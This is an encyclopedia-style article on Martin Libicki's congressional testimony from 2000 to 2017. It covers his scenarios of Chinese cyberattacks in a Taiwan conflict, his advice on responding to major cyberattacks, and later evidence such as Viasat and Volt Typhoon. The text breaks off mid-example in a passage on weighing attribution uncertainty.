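# Martin Libicki's congressional testimony on cyberattacks, China and national response

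## Martin Libicki and his appearances before Congress

Martin C. Libicki is an American scholar of cyberwar. He spent much of his career at the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organization with long ties to the US Air Force, and later taught at the US Naval Academy. Between 2000 and 2017 he testified at least six times, including five times to House committees and once to a commission that advises Congress. All but the first appearance concerned cybersecurity, and most dealt with how another state might use cyberattacks against the United States and what Washington should do about it. He was usually more skeptical than the members who had called the hearing, both about how much an attacker could achieve and about how much good retaliation would do.

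Libicki trained as an economist, and his testimony repeatedly weighs the drawbacks and benefits of a response. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's witness biography, *Dr. Martin C. Libicki* (2011), lists 12 years at the National Defense University, three on the Navy staff working on industrial preparedness, and three as an energy and minerals analyst at the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress. At RAND he was a senior management scientist, and his work extended beyond computers to studies he co-wrote on how insurgencies and terrorist groups end. By March 2017 he held the Keyser Chair of Cybersecurity Studies at the Naval Academy and kept an adjunct post at RAND. The U.S. Naval Academy's page *Dr. Martin Libicki* also lists his 2016 textbook, *Cyberspace in Peace and War*.

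### The testimonies

- 13 September 2000: Libicki (2000), *The Role of Technical Standards in Today's Society and in the Future*, to the Subcommittee on Technology of the House Committee on Science (2000), on how standards bring order to fast-changing information technology.
- 27 January 2011: Libicki (2011), *Chinese Use of Cyberwar as an Anti-Access Strategy*, to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, on whether China might use cyberattacks to keep American forces out of a war over Taiwan or slow their arrival.
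- 20 March 2013: *Managing September 12 in Cyberspace*, to the cybersecurity subcommittee of the House Committee on Homeland Security, at its hearing *Cyber Threats from China, Russia, and Iran* (2013), on how the government should conduct itself after a major cyberattack.
- 21 March 2013: Libicki (2013), *Managing September 12th in Cyberspace*, to the House Foreign Affairs Subcommittee on Europe, Eurasia, and Emerging Threats, on the same subject.
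- 4 March 2015: *Sharing Information About Threats Is Not a Cybersecurity Panacea*, to the same subcommittee of the House Committee on Homeland Security, at its hearing *Industry Perspectives on the President's Cybersecurity Information-Sharing Proposal* (2015), on how far exchanging warnings between companies and government would help.
- 1 March 2017: Libicki (2017), *It Takes More than Offensive Capability to Have an Effective Cyberdeterrence Posture*, to the House Committee on Armed Services, on what the United States would need, besides the ability to hack back, to deter cyberattacks.

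All six titles appear in RAND's list of his publications, *Martin C. Libicki*, which includes nothing later than 2017. The list does not separate testimony from other work and might omit statements he made for another employer, so six is a minimum.

The commission that heard him in 2011 advises Congress but is not one of its committees. Congress created it in 2000 to report on how trade and economic ties with China affect national security. Congressional leaders choose its members, who are not legislators, and it can recommend laws but cannot vote on them.

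The House Committee on Homeland Security printed Libicki's statement of 20 March 2013 with a notice from RAND that the opinions were his alone and not those of RAND or its research sponsors. In 2017 Libicki extended the disclaimer to the Naval Academy, the Navy and the rest of the federal government.

### The two books behind them

Libicki developed most of his positions in two RAND books before presenting them to Congress. *Cyberdeterrence and Cyberwar* (Libicki, 2009) argues that cyberspace has its own rules, so ideas about deterrence and warfighting from other kinds of war do not reliably apply. *Crisis and Escalation in Cyberspace* (Libicki, 2012) argues that governments can manage a crisis over a cyberattack if they reduce other states' incentives to start one, control the story they tell about it, and keep any fighting from escalating. His 2013 testimonies summarize and extend the later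 book.

The Air Force paid for Libicki's 2009 RAND book, *Cyberdeterrence and Cyberwar*, while the Pentagon was setting up US Cyber Command, the military headquarters for operations in computer networks. The reviewer for Strategic Studies Quarterly thought the book was meant to inform that effort. In the book's summary, Libicki told the Air Force not to make attacks on enemy civilian networks a priority investment and named defense as its most important activity in cyberspace. RAND's press release, *U.S. Must Focus on Protecting Critical Computer Networks from Cyber Attack* (2009), added that the country might first want to try diplomatic, economic and prosecutorial measures against attackers.

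Libicki reasoned that a bomb destroys by its own force, but an intruder in a computer network depends on a flaw in the target. A system follows its code and settings, and in a complex system these differ from what its designers and operators want. An attack that exploits the difference also exposes it, and the owner can then repair it. Libicki therefore concluded that the effects of a cyberattack are mostly temporary, and that a method that worked once may fail later because using it revealed the flaw. Both conclusions run through all his later testimony.

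"There is, in the end, no forced entry in cyberspace," Libicki wrote in his 2009 book, and he thought it only a modest exaggeration to say that organizations are as vulnerable as they want to be. The exaggeration is greater for industrial control systems, the computers and software that run equipment such as power plants and pipelines. Libicki himself told the House Committee on Homeland Security in 2013 that flaws in such software were so common that fixing them completely would take a long time. He recommended disconnecting the systems from the internet, which operators can do, though at some expense.

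### The terms he used

A cyberattack disrupts a system or corrupts the information in it, while cyber espionage takes information and leaves the system running. In an August 2012 cyberattack, a virus named Shamoon struck three-quarters of the computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, and replaced corporate data with a picture of a burning American flag. Copying an oil company's exploration data without disturbing its computers would be espionage.

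Espionage and cyberattacks begin with the same kind of break-in. Libicki pointed out in 2017 that a defender who finds an intruder can rarely tell whether he came to spy or to prepare a later attack. The target sometimes gives a clue. A power plant's control system holds little information worth stealing, so finding a foreign intruder there suggests preparation for an attack.

Libicki also distinguished two uses of cyberattacks in war. One, operational cyberwar, means attacking military systems to help win or delay a physical fight. His standard example in the RAND book is disabling a surface-to-air missile system long enough for aircraft to bomb a nuclear facility under construction. He gave operational cyberwar a niche role, as a capability worth having because it is fairly inexpensive but best used sparingly. A commander might sensibly try a cyberattack in the hope of making a raid easier,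 but should be wary of making the raid depend on it.

Strategic cyberwar is the use of cyberattacks on a country's civilian life, such as its power supply, to coerce its government into changing its decisions. For example, a state might black out a rival's capital and threaten more blackouts until the rival withdraws its troops. Libicki doubted that this would work. He argued that bombing campaigns tend to succeed when a society becomes convinced that things will only get worse, but a society under cyberattack finds and repairs its weak points, so it has reason to expect things to improve.

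That argument relies on a proposed mechanism, with little direct evidence for or against it. It assumes that defenders repair flaws faster than attackers find new ones. Libicki conceded in the same book that no one knew how destructive a strategic cyberattack would be. Estimates of the damage cyberattacks were already doing in the United States ranged from a few billion to hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

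Attribution is working out who carried out a cyberattack, and with what confidence. The 2009 book opens with a case from Estonia, where the government moved a Russian war memorial out of central Tallinn in April 2007 and Russian-speaking residents rioted. Thousands of hijacked computers then flooded government and bank websites with traffic in a distributed denial-of-service attack. Investigators traced some of the traffic to the Kremlin. Russia denied responsibility and did not welcome investigators, and in January 2008 an Estonian court convicted one man, an Estonian of Russian descent, for at least part of the attack. Libicki argued that the traffic could not establish who was responsible. It could have come from outraged hackers, organized criminals, or Russian officials acting on their own or on orders, so retaliation might have hit the wrong party.

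Deterrence, in the broad sense, is preventing an attack by convincing the attacker that it would lose too much or gain too little. During the Cold War, neither superpower launched a nuclear attack on the other because each expected devastating retaliation. Each could also expect to know who had attacked it, and that its thousandth bomb would be as powerful as its first. Libicki argued that a state retaliating through cyberspace could not count on either.

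In his 2017 testimony, Libicki used "deterrence" more narrowly, to mean "the use of threats to compel others to restrain themselves". At the same hearing, the House Committee on Armed Services' *Cyber Warfare in the 21st Century* (2017), the strategist Peter Singer of the New America Foundation gave equal weight to deterrence by denial, in which better defenses and quicker recovery leave the attacker with less to gain. Libicki also favored strong defenses and was skeptical only of deterrence by threat.

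Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict as each side responds to the other. Ilan Berman of the American Foreign Policy Council, who testified beside Libicki on 20 March 2013, described what looked like its early stages. According to his statement to the House Committee on Homeland Security, at least five cyberattacks had struck Iran's nuclear program in two years, and Iranian officials had concluded that conflict with the West had begun. Between September 2012 and January 2013, a group that US officials linked to Iran mounted denial-of-service attacks on Bank of America, JPMorgan Chase and Citigroup.

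### Washington's mood in 2012 and 2013

Official alarm about cyberattacks was near a peak when Libicki testified twice in 2013. In October 2012 Leon Panetta, then secretary of defense, had warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor", saying that an aggressor could derail trains loaded with lethal chemicals, contaminate the water supply of major cities or shut down the power grid across large parts of the country. Early in 2013, according to a later account by the Cato Institute, the head of the Department of Homeland Security said that a "cyber 9/11" could happen "imminently". By referring to September 12 in his title, Libicki took up that comparison and shifted attention to the day after an attack.

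Jason Healey of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research group, reminded the House Committee on Armed Services in 2017 that the House had heard testimony warning of an "electronic Pearl Harbor" as early as June 1991.

On 12 March 2013, eight days before Libicki's first appearance that month, the Director of National Intelligence, James Clapper, ranked cyber as the top threat to national security. The same day, General Keith Alexander, the head of Cyber Command, told Congress that he was establishing 13 teams able to attack foreign networks if American networks suffered a major attack. Mazzetti and Sanger (2013) reported that this was the first time the Obama administration had publicly admitted developing cyberweapons for use in wartime.

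Clapper ranked the cyber threat first but assessed only a "remote" chance of a major cyberattack on American infrastructure in the next two years that would cause long and widespread disruption. Most actors would lack the technical skill, according to the passage that Benton quoted in *Is All The Talk About Cyberwarfare Just Hype?* At the hearings, the ranking counted for more than the probability. Patrick Meehan, who chaired the hearing on 20 March, cited the ranking but not the probability in his opening remarks. The next day, at the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Cyber Attacks* (2013), Representative Jeff Duncan read the "remote chance" sentence aloud as a reason why the hearing was timely.

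That August, Libicki published a commentary in Foreign Affairs, *Don't Buy the Cyberhype* (2013). It began by observing that most of Washington seemed to think a major cyberattack on critical infrastructure was inevitable.

The strongest evidence Congress heard that spring was about theft. In February 2013 the security company Mandiant had published a report on a hacking group it called APT1 (Advanced Persistent Threat 1), which it identified as Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army, China's military, headquartered in Shanghai. Richard Bejtlich, Mandiant's chief security officer, testified at both March hearings. He told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the unit had been stealing from a broad range of victims since at least 2006, and that it was one of about 20 groups Mandiant believed were operating from China. Dana Rohrabacher, who chaired the House Committee on Foreign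 Affairs hearing, noted that the victims' industries matched ones China had marked as strategic, including four of the seven emerging industries in its five-year plan.

Rohrabacher called this "commercial warfare" and wanted retaliation and sanctions. In the terms above, it was cyber espionage on a very large scale, and it was not evidence of whether China could or would black out an American city. The report's more lasting effect was on attribution. Libicki observed in 2017 that once private firms named attackers in public, the US government could make a case against another country without revealing its own sources and methods.

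Mandiant based its conclusion on years of observations, but a government in a crisis may have only hours to reach one, as events around the two hearings showed. On 20 March, as Meehan's subcommittee met, attacks were disrupting banks and broadcasters in South Korea, and Meehan noted that many people blamed North Korea. By the next morning, South Korea had reported tracing the attacks to China, and Rohrabacher was wondering aloud whether China and North Korea were working together.

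### Stuxnet

Libicki's most frequent example was Stuxnet, malicious software that sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium-enrichment plant at Natanz. Security researchers discovered it in 2010. It reached the plant's industrial control system and changed the centrifuges' speed until some failed, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Press reports named the United States and Israel as its makers, but neither government had acknowledged making it when Libicki testified in 2013. In a footnote to his 2017 statement, Libicki wrote that Israel had since publicly declared that it made Stuxnet with the United States; he cited an English translation of the Israeli military's strategy.

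Stuxnet proved that code could break machinery, and people who feared for the American power grid could cite it, but Libicki emphasized how difficult the attack had been. He told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the attackers had needed many tries to get the effect they wanted, and that Iran may have learned of the sabotage only from reports in the *New York Times*. He said that without independent inspectors visiting the plant, even the attackers might have had little idea of the damage. He took this as a warning about escalation, since a government can hardly use a cyberattack to send a measured signal if the other side does not notice the attack and the sender cannot see its effects.

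In 2017 Libicki told the House Committee on Armed Services that nobody doubted American skill at cyberattacks, and he cited Stuxnet as evidence. Any country that others credited with Stuxnet had shown an impressive capability, he said, and for deterrence that reputation mattered more than whether the credit was deserved. He also wrote that decades of cyberattacks had caused physical destruction twice, at Natanz and at a German blast furnace, and that no one had yet been harmed as a direct result.

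## Would China use cyberattacks in a war over Taiwan? The 2011 testimony

China claims Taiwan, a self-governing island off its coast, and has threatened to take it by force if necessary. The United States is deliberately vague about whether it would defend the island. If it did, many of its forces would first have to cross the Pacific, so China would gain from keeping them out of the region or delaying their arrival. This is called an anti-access strategy, and on 27 January 2011 the commission that advises Congress on China held a hearing on it. Libicki testified about the part cyberattacks might play.

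Libicki answered with two scenarios in a short written statement that RAND published. In both, Taiwan moves toward independence and China decides to invade. The scenarios differ in what China expects the United States to do.

### Blacking out the Midwest

In one example of strategic cyberwar, China would attack the American power grid and black out the Midwest before invading Taiwan. It might do this if it thought the United States might intervene but could be pressured into staying out. China would be warning Americans that a war in Asia would hurt them in their own cities.

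Libicki thought that a Chinese cyberattack meant to coerce Americans by causing a blackout would backfire. He assumed that Americans would know who caused the blackout, since it could not coerce them otherwise. But they would then probably want to fight, judging by their reaction to Pearl Harbor and the attacks of 11 September 2001. He added that the Chinese take history seriously and would likely expect this reaction.

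The blackout would also undermine China's own case for the war. Without it, Beijing could argue that Taiwan is a Chinese province, separated by an accident of history, and that retaking it implies no designs on Japan, South Korea or the Philippines. A blackout would instead signal that China is rising, the United States is falling, and Washington dares not act in China's part of the Pacific. If the United States then stayed out of the war, and especially if it looked frightened, its Asian allies would doubt its promises to them. The blackout would therefore give the United States a new reason to intervene.

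The argument about allies is the stronger of the two, because the damage to American alliances would not depend on public anger. Pearl Harbor and September 11 each killed thousands of people, while a blackout might kill few and be over in days, so neither is good evidence of how Americans would react to a blackout. The argument about allies does depend on Chinese leaders foreseeing the damage, and Libicki wrote only that they "very well might".

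### Corrupting the deployment database

Now suppose China assumes the United States will intervene and wants to delay it. If American forces arrive late enough, the war may be over, or Chinese troops may at least be firmly established on the island. China therefore wages operational cyberwar by attacking US military information systems, hoping to corrupt their data.

Libicki's example came from James Mulvenon, a former RAND colleague, who had told the commission that China might corrupt the U.S. military's deployment database. Larry Wortzel, who co-chaired the hearing, explained that the database consisted of preplanned lists of which forces and supplies must move, and in what order, to support an operation. He said the lists generally traveled over the unclassified parts of the Defense Department's networks, which he thought was unfortunate.

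This plan makes much more sense for China. It would directly affect the fighting, and the enemy's logistics are an ordinary target in a war that China already expects. Unlike the blackout, it would not publicly challenge Washington to respond, because few Americans know or care how military logistics works and the attack might not reach the news until after the war.

Wortzel asked about just-in-time logistics, in which supplies arrive shortly before units need them. According to the transcript in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China’s Active Defense Strategy and Its Regional Impact* (2011), Libicki expected people to keep track of large items in their heads during a cyberattack, but he thought confusion over small things such as repair parts would cause bottlenecks. He suspected the system had more slack than it appeared to, because people who depend on logistics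 tend to hide away a few extra supplies. He did not know whether that would be enough, and he wanted the military to build in checks that would show when its data was no longer reasonable.

If Chinese forces have already made irrevocable moves and Washington has already decided to fight, American forces deploy anyway and work around the damage. Libicki was more interested in a variant in which China attacks the database, then waits for signs that the attack has worked, probably through listening posts its military already has inside unclassified American networks. China invades if US forces seem badly stalled, and otherwise stands down and perhaps denies everything.

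That possibility determines the order in which he thought the United States should act after a large attack on its military systems:

1. Ask whether a war is coming soon. Unless the attack has broken hardware, its effects are temporary and the period of weakness lasts days, so an enemy who means to exploit it must move within days.
2. If there are signs of preparation but no war yet, appear unaffected, so that China has less reason to go ahead.
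3. Restore the systems.
4. Only then, consider how to respond to the cyberattack itself. If China has invaded, this hardly matters, because the invasion is what needs an answer.

In his spoken testimony, Libicki stressed that the first question should not be who carried out the attack. A government that started with that question could spend the few days it had investigating.

The second step is the hardest, and Libicki told the commissioners that he had no easy answer. The intruder watching the performance may also be reading the damage reports. He said commanders can count an enemy's ships and aircraft and compare them with their own, but they have nothing similar to count in cyberspace.

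Libicki also wrote that he did not know whether a cyberattack on American forces would work, and he doubted that anyone else did. If the military knew which flaws such an attack would use, it would presumably have fixed them. Each country might know only its own side of the question, China its capabilities and the United States its weaknesses, and they were not sharing this information.

Libicki thought China's belief that a cyberattack would work might matter more than whether it actually would. Chinese leaders debating whether to invade Taiwan might go ahead because they trusted a cyberattack to even the odds. If the cyberattack then failed, American forces would be better placed, but the war would already have started. He therefore wanted the Pentagon to find out how much a cyberattack could disrupt its missions, learn to fight through one, and make sure China knew it could. He was not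 sure the Pentagon had done even the first of these.

Libicki concluded that the threat of strategic cyberwar was "probably overblown", but that the Defense Department needed to take operational cyberwar seriously enough to work out in detail how it would carry out its missions under a full-scale attack.

### The commissioners' objections

Dennis Shea, one of the commissioners, asked whether China might black out Japan to keep it out of a Taiwan war, or Vietnam to stop it pushing back in the South China Sea. Libicki was much less sure about these countries than about the United States. He said the answer would depend on each country's political culture. He also said that power was unreliable in many places, and compared it to the service from Pepco, Washington's electricity company.

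He also described a dilemma for China. If it announced that it had caused a blackout in Tokyo, it would get the credit but also the blame, and Japan was an important trading partner. If it said nothing, the blackout might not coerce anyone, and the public might blame the power company's incompetence instead. He called this "a real crap shoot". So his confidence that blackouts make poor threats applied mainly to the United States, and a Taiwan war might well depend on whether Japan let American forces use its bases.

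Libicki had said that a conflict fought only in cyberspace would probably become a contest of "mutual irritation", in which each side made life worse for the other and neither surrendered. Carolyn Bartholomew, the other co-chair, pressed him on the American case with a more serious scenario, in which an attacker might take down the power in five major cities and refuse to restore it until the government met its demands.

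Libicki answered that this might not be possible. He said that defenders make cyberspace because they choose the software, the settings and the rules of access. He found it very difficult to imagine an attack that the operators of a power system could not somehow bring under control. He told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that a power company that could not recover from a cyberattack would be "a really feckless power company". He also recalled Cyber ShockWave, an exercise held about a year earlier in which a virus stopped the entire phone system. None of the people playing the National Security Council thought to call Verizon to ask what was going on.

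He presented this as a hunch, and it only partly answers her point. Operators may well restore power eventually, but the attacker in her scenario needs to keep it off only until the government gives in. A few days might be enough to affect the decision in a crisis over Taiwan. His answer also depends on attackers being unable to return immediately after they are removed.

Libicki assumed this because an attack reveals the flaw it uses, an argument he had also made in his 2009 book. Earlier in the session, he had said that publicity sets off something like an immune response, which "makes it harder to do the next time". People had thought a system with no internet connection was fairly safe until Stuxnet made them look again at their USB ports. He contrasted cyberattacks with missiles, which a country can test before a war. China therefore could not rehearse the attack on the deployment database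 without risking losing the ability to use it.

The sharpest disagreement was over supply-chain attacks, in which a manufacturer hides a weakness in the products it sells. Michael Wessel, another commissioner, had raised the possibility that the American phone company Sprint would use equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications firm. Libicki thought the danger was real, but that such an attack would be unattractive to China because it carried a "20-year penalty". A country might gain one advantage, but once the world believed that it sold doctored products, it would lose its place in the market and might never recover it. He added that China had at least as much cause to worry, since American companies led the world in software.

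Bartholomew was "not as sanguine". She thought China could reduce the penalty by denying everything. It could also count on others not to punish it, because its market was too big and important and some buyers would have no other supplier. She then questioned the other witness, Dean Cheng of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group.

Libicki and Bartholomew have each turned out to be partly right. Several Western governments have since kept Huawei out of their newest phone networks, largely on suspicion, so a company can lose sales even before an attack is proven. Yet Huawei remains one of the world's largest makers of network equipment, as Bartholomew's second and third points would suggest. Libicki's argument is also weaker for the case the hearing was about, because a government that has decided to invade Taiwan must already expect to lose a great deal of trade, and losing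 some future sales as well may matter little to it.

### Intrusions at Transportation Command's contractors

The first substantial evidence on the database scenario came from the Senate Armed Services Committee's 2014 *Inquiry into Cyber Intrusions Affecting U.S. Transportation Command Contractors*, which examined how often hackers had broken into these companies. Transportation Command moves American troops and equipment around the world, and it depends heavily on private companies. Airlines provided more than 90 percent of its passenger capacity, and its commander estimated that over 90 percent of the military's deployment and distribution transactions ran on unclassified systems. The inquiry's footnotes cite both Mulvenon and Libicki's 2011 statement on the prospect that China would try to slow an American deployment.

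The committee counted about 50 intrusions and other incidents in the twelve months from June 2012. At least 20 were successful break-ins by sophisticated groups of the kind usually tied to governments. Investigators attributed all 20 to China, but Transportation Command knew of only two of them.

That last figure is the sum of two counts. The committee questioned 11 contractors, and three of them reported a total of 32 intrusions. Eleven of these were Chinese, and the command knew of one. The FBI and the Defense Department knew of at least nine more, and the command knew of one of those. The total known to the command is given as one in the full inquiry's introduction, but the Senate Armed Services Committee's summary, *SASC investigation finds Chinese intrusions into key defense contractors*, confirms two. More than 80 companies had contracts that required them to report intrusions, and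 by August 2013 the command had received two reports. None of the contractors that discussed this requirement with the committee understood it as the command did.

The intruders were spying. They took flight details and passwords for encrypted email from one airline in the military's reserve fleet, and in 2012 they got into several systems aboard a commercial ship under contract to the command. The committee did not report that anyone had corrupted deployment data. Still, a spy who can read a shipping company's schedules is well placed to alter them later, and can also do the monitoring that Libicki's waiting variant requires. The inquiry confirms his complaint that the military did not know its own exposure. It also shows that he defined the target too narrowly, because an attacker could delay a deployment through an airline or a shipper without touching the military's database.

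### Viasat

Russia carried out something close to the database scenario on 24 February 2022. About an hour before its troops crossed into Ukraine, hackers sent commands that erased key data from tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network owned by Viasat, an American company. Ukraine's military used the network. The United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia that May.

Russia timed the attack as Libicki would have expected, for the hour when disrupting communications would help it most. The attack supplemented an invasion already under way; Russia did not black out a Western city to deter NATO from intervening. The choice of a commercial satellite network also fits Cheng's warning at the 2011 hearing that some American deployment data traveled over commercial satellites, often owned by third parties.

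The effect on the fighting is harder to judge. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, spoke in March 2022 of a huge loss of communications at the start of the war, but later said that the army had relied mainly on land lines and kept satellite links as a backup. That would be an example of the slack that Libicki suspected in American logistics. But his estimate that the damage would last days was too short here. The attack did not physically break the modems, but Viasat had to ship nearly 30,000 replacements, and some customers waited weeks. The attack also spread beyond the war, cutting off remote monitoring of thousands of wind turbines in Germany.

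### Volt Typhoon

A Chinese state-sponsored hacking group that Microsoft calls Volt Typhoon has broken into American infrastructure since at least 2021. Its intrusions are the most important evidence for judging the 2011 testimony because they involve the same two countries and their targets include civilian utilities of the kind Libicki thought China would be unwise to attack.

In May 2023 Microsoft and the American government, with close allies, disclosed the campaign. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) reports that Microsoft had medium confidence that the group wanted to be able to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis. In February 2024 CISA, the federal agency for cybersecurity and infrastructure, published *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*. It reported that American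 agencies had confirmed break-ins at communications, energy, transportation and water organizations, including some on Guam, the Pacific island that hosts major American bases. In some networks the intruders had kept their access for at least five years.

The agencies had high confidence that this was pre-positioning, meaning the group was gaining hidden access in peacetime so it could disrupt systems later. They based this judgment on the intruders' behavior. The intruders repeatedly stole passwords to keep their access current, but otherwise explored the networks and took little. In one case, they probably copied the password database from three servers over four years. They mostly used tools already on the victims' computers, which made them hard to notice. In one confirmed case, they had reached a control system and were in a position to reach another.

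Some of the best evidence that this is preparation for Libicki's blackout, rather than for his delayed deployment, comes from a meeting in Geneva in December 2024, which the *Wall Street Journal* reported the following April. According to the Benton Institute's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks*, Chinese officials linked years of intrusions at ports, water utilities and airports to growing American support for Taiwan. They had previously tended to blame a criminal group or accuse the United States of imagining things. A passage quoted in Schneier's *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon* calls the remarks "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", but most of the Americans present took them as an admission. SecurityWeek reported that American officials concluded the attacks were meant to scare the United States away from involvement.

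On that reading, Libicki misjudged what Chinese leaders would find attractive. He was considering an actual blackout, which would outrage the public and turn Taiwan into a test of American power. A private hint that China could cause one would do neither. It would also ease the dilemma he described to Shea, since China could let American officials know it was in their utilities while denying it to everyone else. American intelligence agencies judged in March 2026 that Beijing would prefer to gain Taiwan without force, as The Washington Times (2026) reported, and a standing threat to American cities could help it do so for years.

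The first argument for the operational reading is the choice of targets. American forces would need ports, airports and communications between the United States and Asia, along with the utilities on Guam, to reach Taiwan. In their 2024 assessment, the intelligence agencies expected that China, if it thought war was imminent, would consider cyberattacks to deter American action and also "interfere with the deployment of U.S. forces", as quoted by CSC 2.0, the successor to a cybersecurity commission that Congress created. The 2026 assessment is even closer to Libicki's second scenario. In it, the agencies said that if the United States intervened over Taiwan, it would probably suffer "significant but recoverable disruptions to the transportation sector from Chinese cyber attacks". Lin (2026) quoted that forecast in *Taking a Bigger Byte* to the same commission that had heard Libicki.

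The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026) criticized the agencies for understating both the cyber risk and China's strategy toward Taiwan.

Lin, who runs a technology company, combined the two readings. He expected China to aim for "selective paralysis", with enough friction to slow American forces and enough disruption in the United States to make intervention less popular. *The Cyber Gap*, a September 2026 report for the Council on Foreign Relations by Ferren, Segal and Doshi, likewise argued that China wanted leverage in peacetime and havoc in war. This view seems the most plausible, because cutting power to a port would both delay an armored brigade and alarm the surrounding city, and China need not decide in advance which effect it wants more. Libicki could treat his scenarios separately because one had a purely civilian target and the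 other a purely military one, but much of what Volt Typhoon has entered serves both civilian and military purposes.

Volt Typhoon is therefore evidence against Libicki's expectation that China would see civilian coercion as unwise, at least when the coercion is only a threat. His prediction that a real blackout would bring the United States into the war is untested, because China has not caused one. We cannot tell from the access alone what China would use it for. In Libicki's terms, an attack before Washington had decided whether to fight would be an attempt to change that decision, while a later attack would be an attempt to slow the ships.

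The campaign also tests Libicki's claim that publicity leads people to improve their defenses. In October 2026, more than three years after the first public warning, Kapko (2026) reported in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* that the group had used a constantly changing network of hijacked devices to enter hundreds of critical infrastructure networks. DiMolfetta (2026) described a three-year operation in *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*, with Energy Department facilities and utilities reportedly among those affected. Libicki meant attacks that do visible damage, and Volt Typhoon has not yet shut anything down. But warnings alone have not kept the group out, which leaves Bartholomew's question about the five cities more open than Libicki's answer suggested.

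## How to respond after a major cyberattack: the 2013 testimony

In March 2013, Libicki told the House Committee on Homeland Security that a cyberattack might do less harm than the cycle of response and counter-response that followed it. He used the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 as a comparison. They killed 3,000 people and did upwards of $200 billion in physical damage. In response, the United States fought two wars over the next dozen years, lost 6,000 people in combat and spent more than $1 trillion extra. Another 10,000 to 20,000 Americans were seriously injured. By this count, which leaves out Iraqi and Afghan deaths, twice as many people died in the response as in the attacks, and the response cost five times as much money. Libicki said he did not mean to criticize those policies.

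The comparison leaves out any attacks the wars prevented, so it does not show that the response to 9/11 was a mistake. In a chapter for the Cato Institute later in 2013, Libicki doubted that two wars were the most cost-effective way to prevent more mass deaths, particularly once airlines had installed hardened cockpit doors.

Libicki gave almost the same testimony the next day to the House Committee on Foreign Affairs, where Dana Rohrabacher had him confirm that 9/11 cost $200 billion. Rohrabacher compared that figure with an estimate that foreign hacking cost the American economy $250 billion a year. He argued that the country was suffering more than a 9/11 every year and doing too little about it, and said, "There has got to be some form of retaliation."

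Libicki's advice came in seven points.

### "Would you like it to be an act of war?"

Libicki first addressed whether a cyberattack is an act of war, the question members most wanted him to answer. He said the answer is "not a conclusion, but a decision". If a neighbor's tanks are heading for the capital, the war has started whatever the government decides. A cyberattack can disrupt life on a large scale and help an army fight, but it cannot occupy a capital or force a change of regime. The victim therefore has time to ask what would most efficiently reduce its future suffering. The best response might be war, repairing the software that let the attackers in, or doing without the network connection they used.

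Libicki had put this more bluntly to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2011, when Michael Wessel asked whether the law on presidential war powers needed updating for cyberwar. Libicki said that people at the Pentagon were always asking whether some cyberattack was an act of war, and that he always answered, "would you like it to be an act of war?" He called the response a matter of choice and not of law. A government could treat the attack as war if that served its interests and it could make the case. It could also respond covertly, ignore the attack, or use it to shape opinion about the other side.

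That overstates the government's freedom, because international law limits when a state may use force in self-defense. Libicki acknowledged this in his Cato chapter, where he discussed the Tallinn Manual, a study by legal experts of how the laws of war apply to cyberattacks. He concluded that a state might lawfully answer a cyberattack with a physical attack of similar consequence, but thought this could still be a terrible idea. His first point is most useful when lawyers have approved a strike and officials still have to decide whether to order it.

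One of Libicki's supporting facts is now out of date. He told the committee, "No one has yet died from it," and nobody had documented a death at the time. In June 2024 criminals used ransomware, which locks up data until the victim pays, to attack Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for several London hospitals. A year later King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust said that a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption. Its review found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result because of the attack.

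Libicki had foreseen deaths of this kind in the Cato chapter, where he wrote that an attack on emergency phone lines might kill people by delaying medical care, and that investigators might have to infer such deaths by guessing what would otherwise have happened. The London case took a year to become public, so there may be other cases that nobody has traced. The London case does not undo his argument, since a hospital's blood tests can fail without the country needing to strike back within hours. But a government can no longer assume that a cyberattack killed no one just because it caused no explosions.

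### Time, stakes and the wrong culprit

Libicki's second point was that a government should take its time before retaliating. Retaliation is meant to influence the people who command the hackers, and although computers work in nanoseconds, people take as long to persuade in cyberspace as anywhere else. The victim also doesn't need to rush to strike first. A country in a nuclear crisis might fear losing its missiles if it waits, but an enemy cannot destroy a country's ability to hack in a first strike. This advice applies only to retaliation. The government must look for signs of war at once, because an attack on military systems might precede an invasion by only days, as Libicki had warned in 2011.

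Libicki worried about plans for "active defense", a loose term that can include attacking the networks through which a hacker sends commands. To do that in the first seconds of an apparent attack, operators would have to be sure it was not spying or a software fault, and that they had found the right network. He also disliked leaving that judgment to an organization with a vested interest in the importance of cyberwarfare.

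The third point was to understand what is at stake. After an attack, retaliation can only help prevent the next one, which may be smaller if the first led companies to take their industrial controls off the internet.

The stakes of espionage were even harder to measure. Libicki's closing remarks to the House Committee on Foreign Affairs made one substantial addition to his testimony of the previous day. He said that terabytes of American data were going to China but that Americans had little idea what happened to it there, and that the country should treat a trillion-dollar problem differently from a billion-dollar one. Greg Autry, an economist with the Coalition for a Prosperous America, took for granted the number Libicki was questioning when he replied that the damage was plainly in the hundreds of billions and that the United States had no duty to prove the exact amount.

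Even a government that knows what it wants from retaliation may not know whom to punish. In 2011, Libicki had given the commission a rule for handling this uncertainty, using Paraguay as a hypothetical attacker. If Washington is fairly confident that Paraguay did it, it should weigh the harm of punishing Paraguay wrongly, multiplied by the chance that Paraguay is innocent, against the harm of doing nothing, multiplied by the chance that Paraguay is guilty.

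Some invented numbers show how the rule works. Let wrongful retaliation cost 10 and failing to answer a guilty country cost 2.

- **At 80 percent confidence,** retaliating has an expected cost of 20 percent of 10, or 2. Holding back costs 80 percent of 2, or 1.6, so the government should hold back.
- **At 90 percent confidence,** the costs are 1 and 1.8, so it should retaliate.
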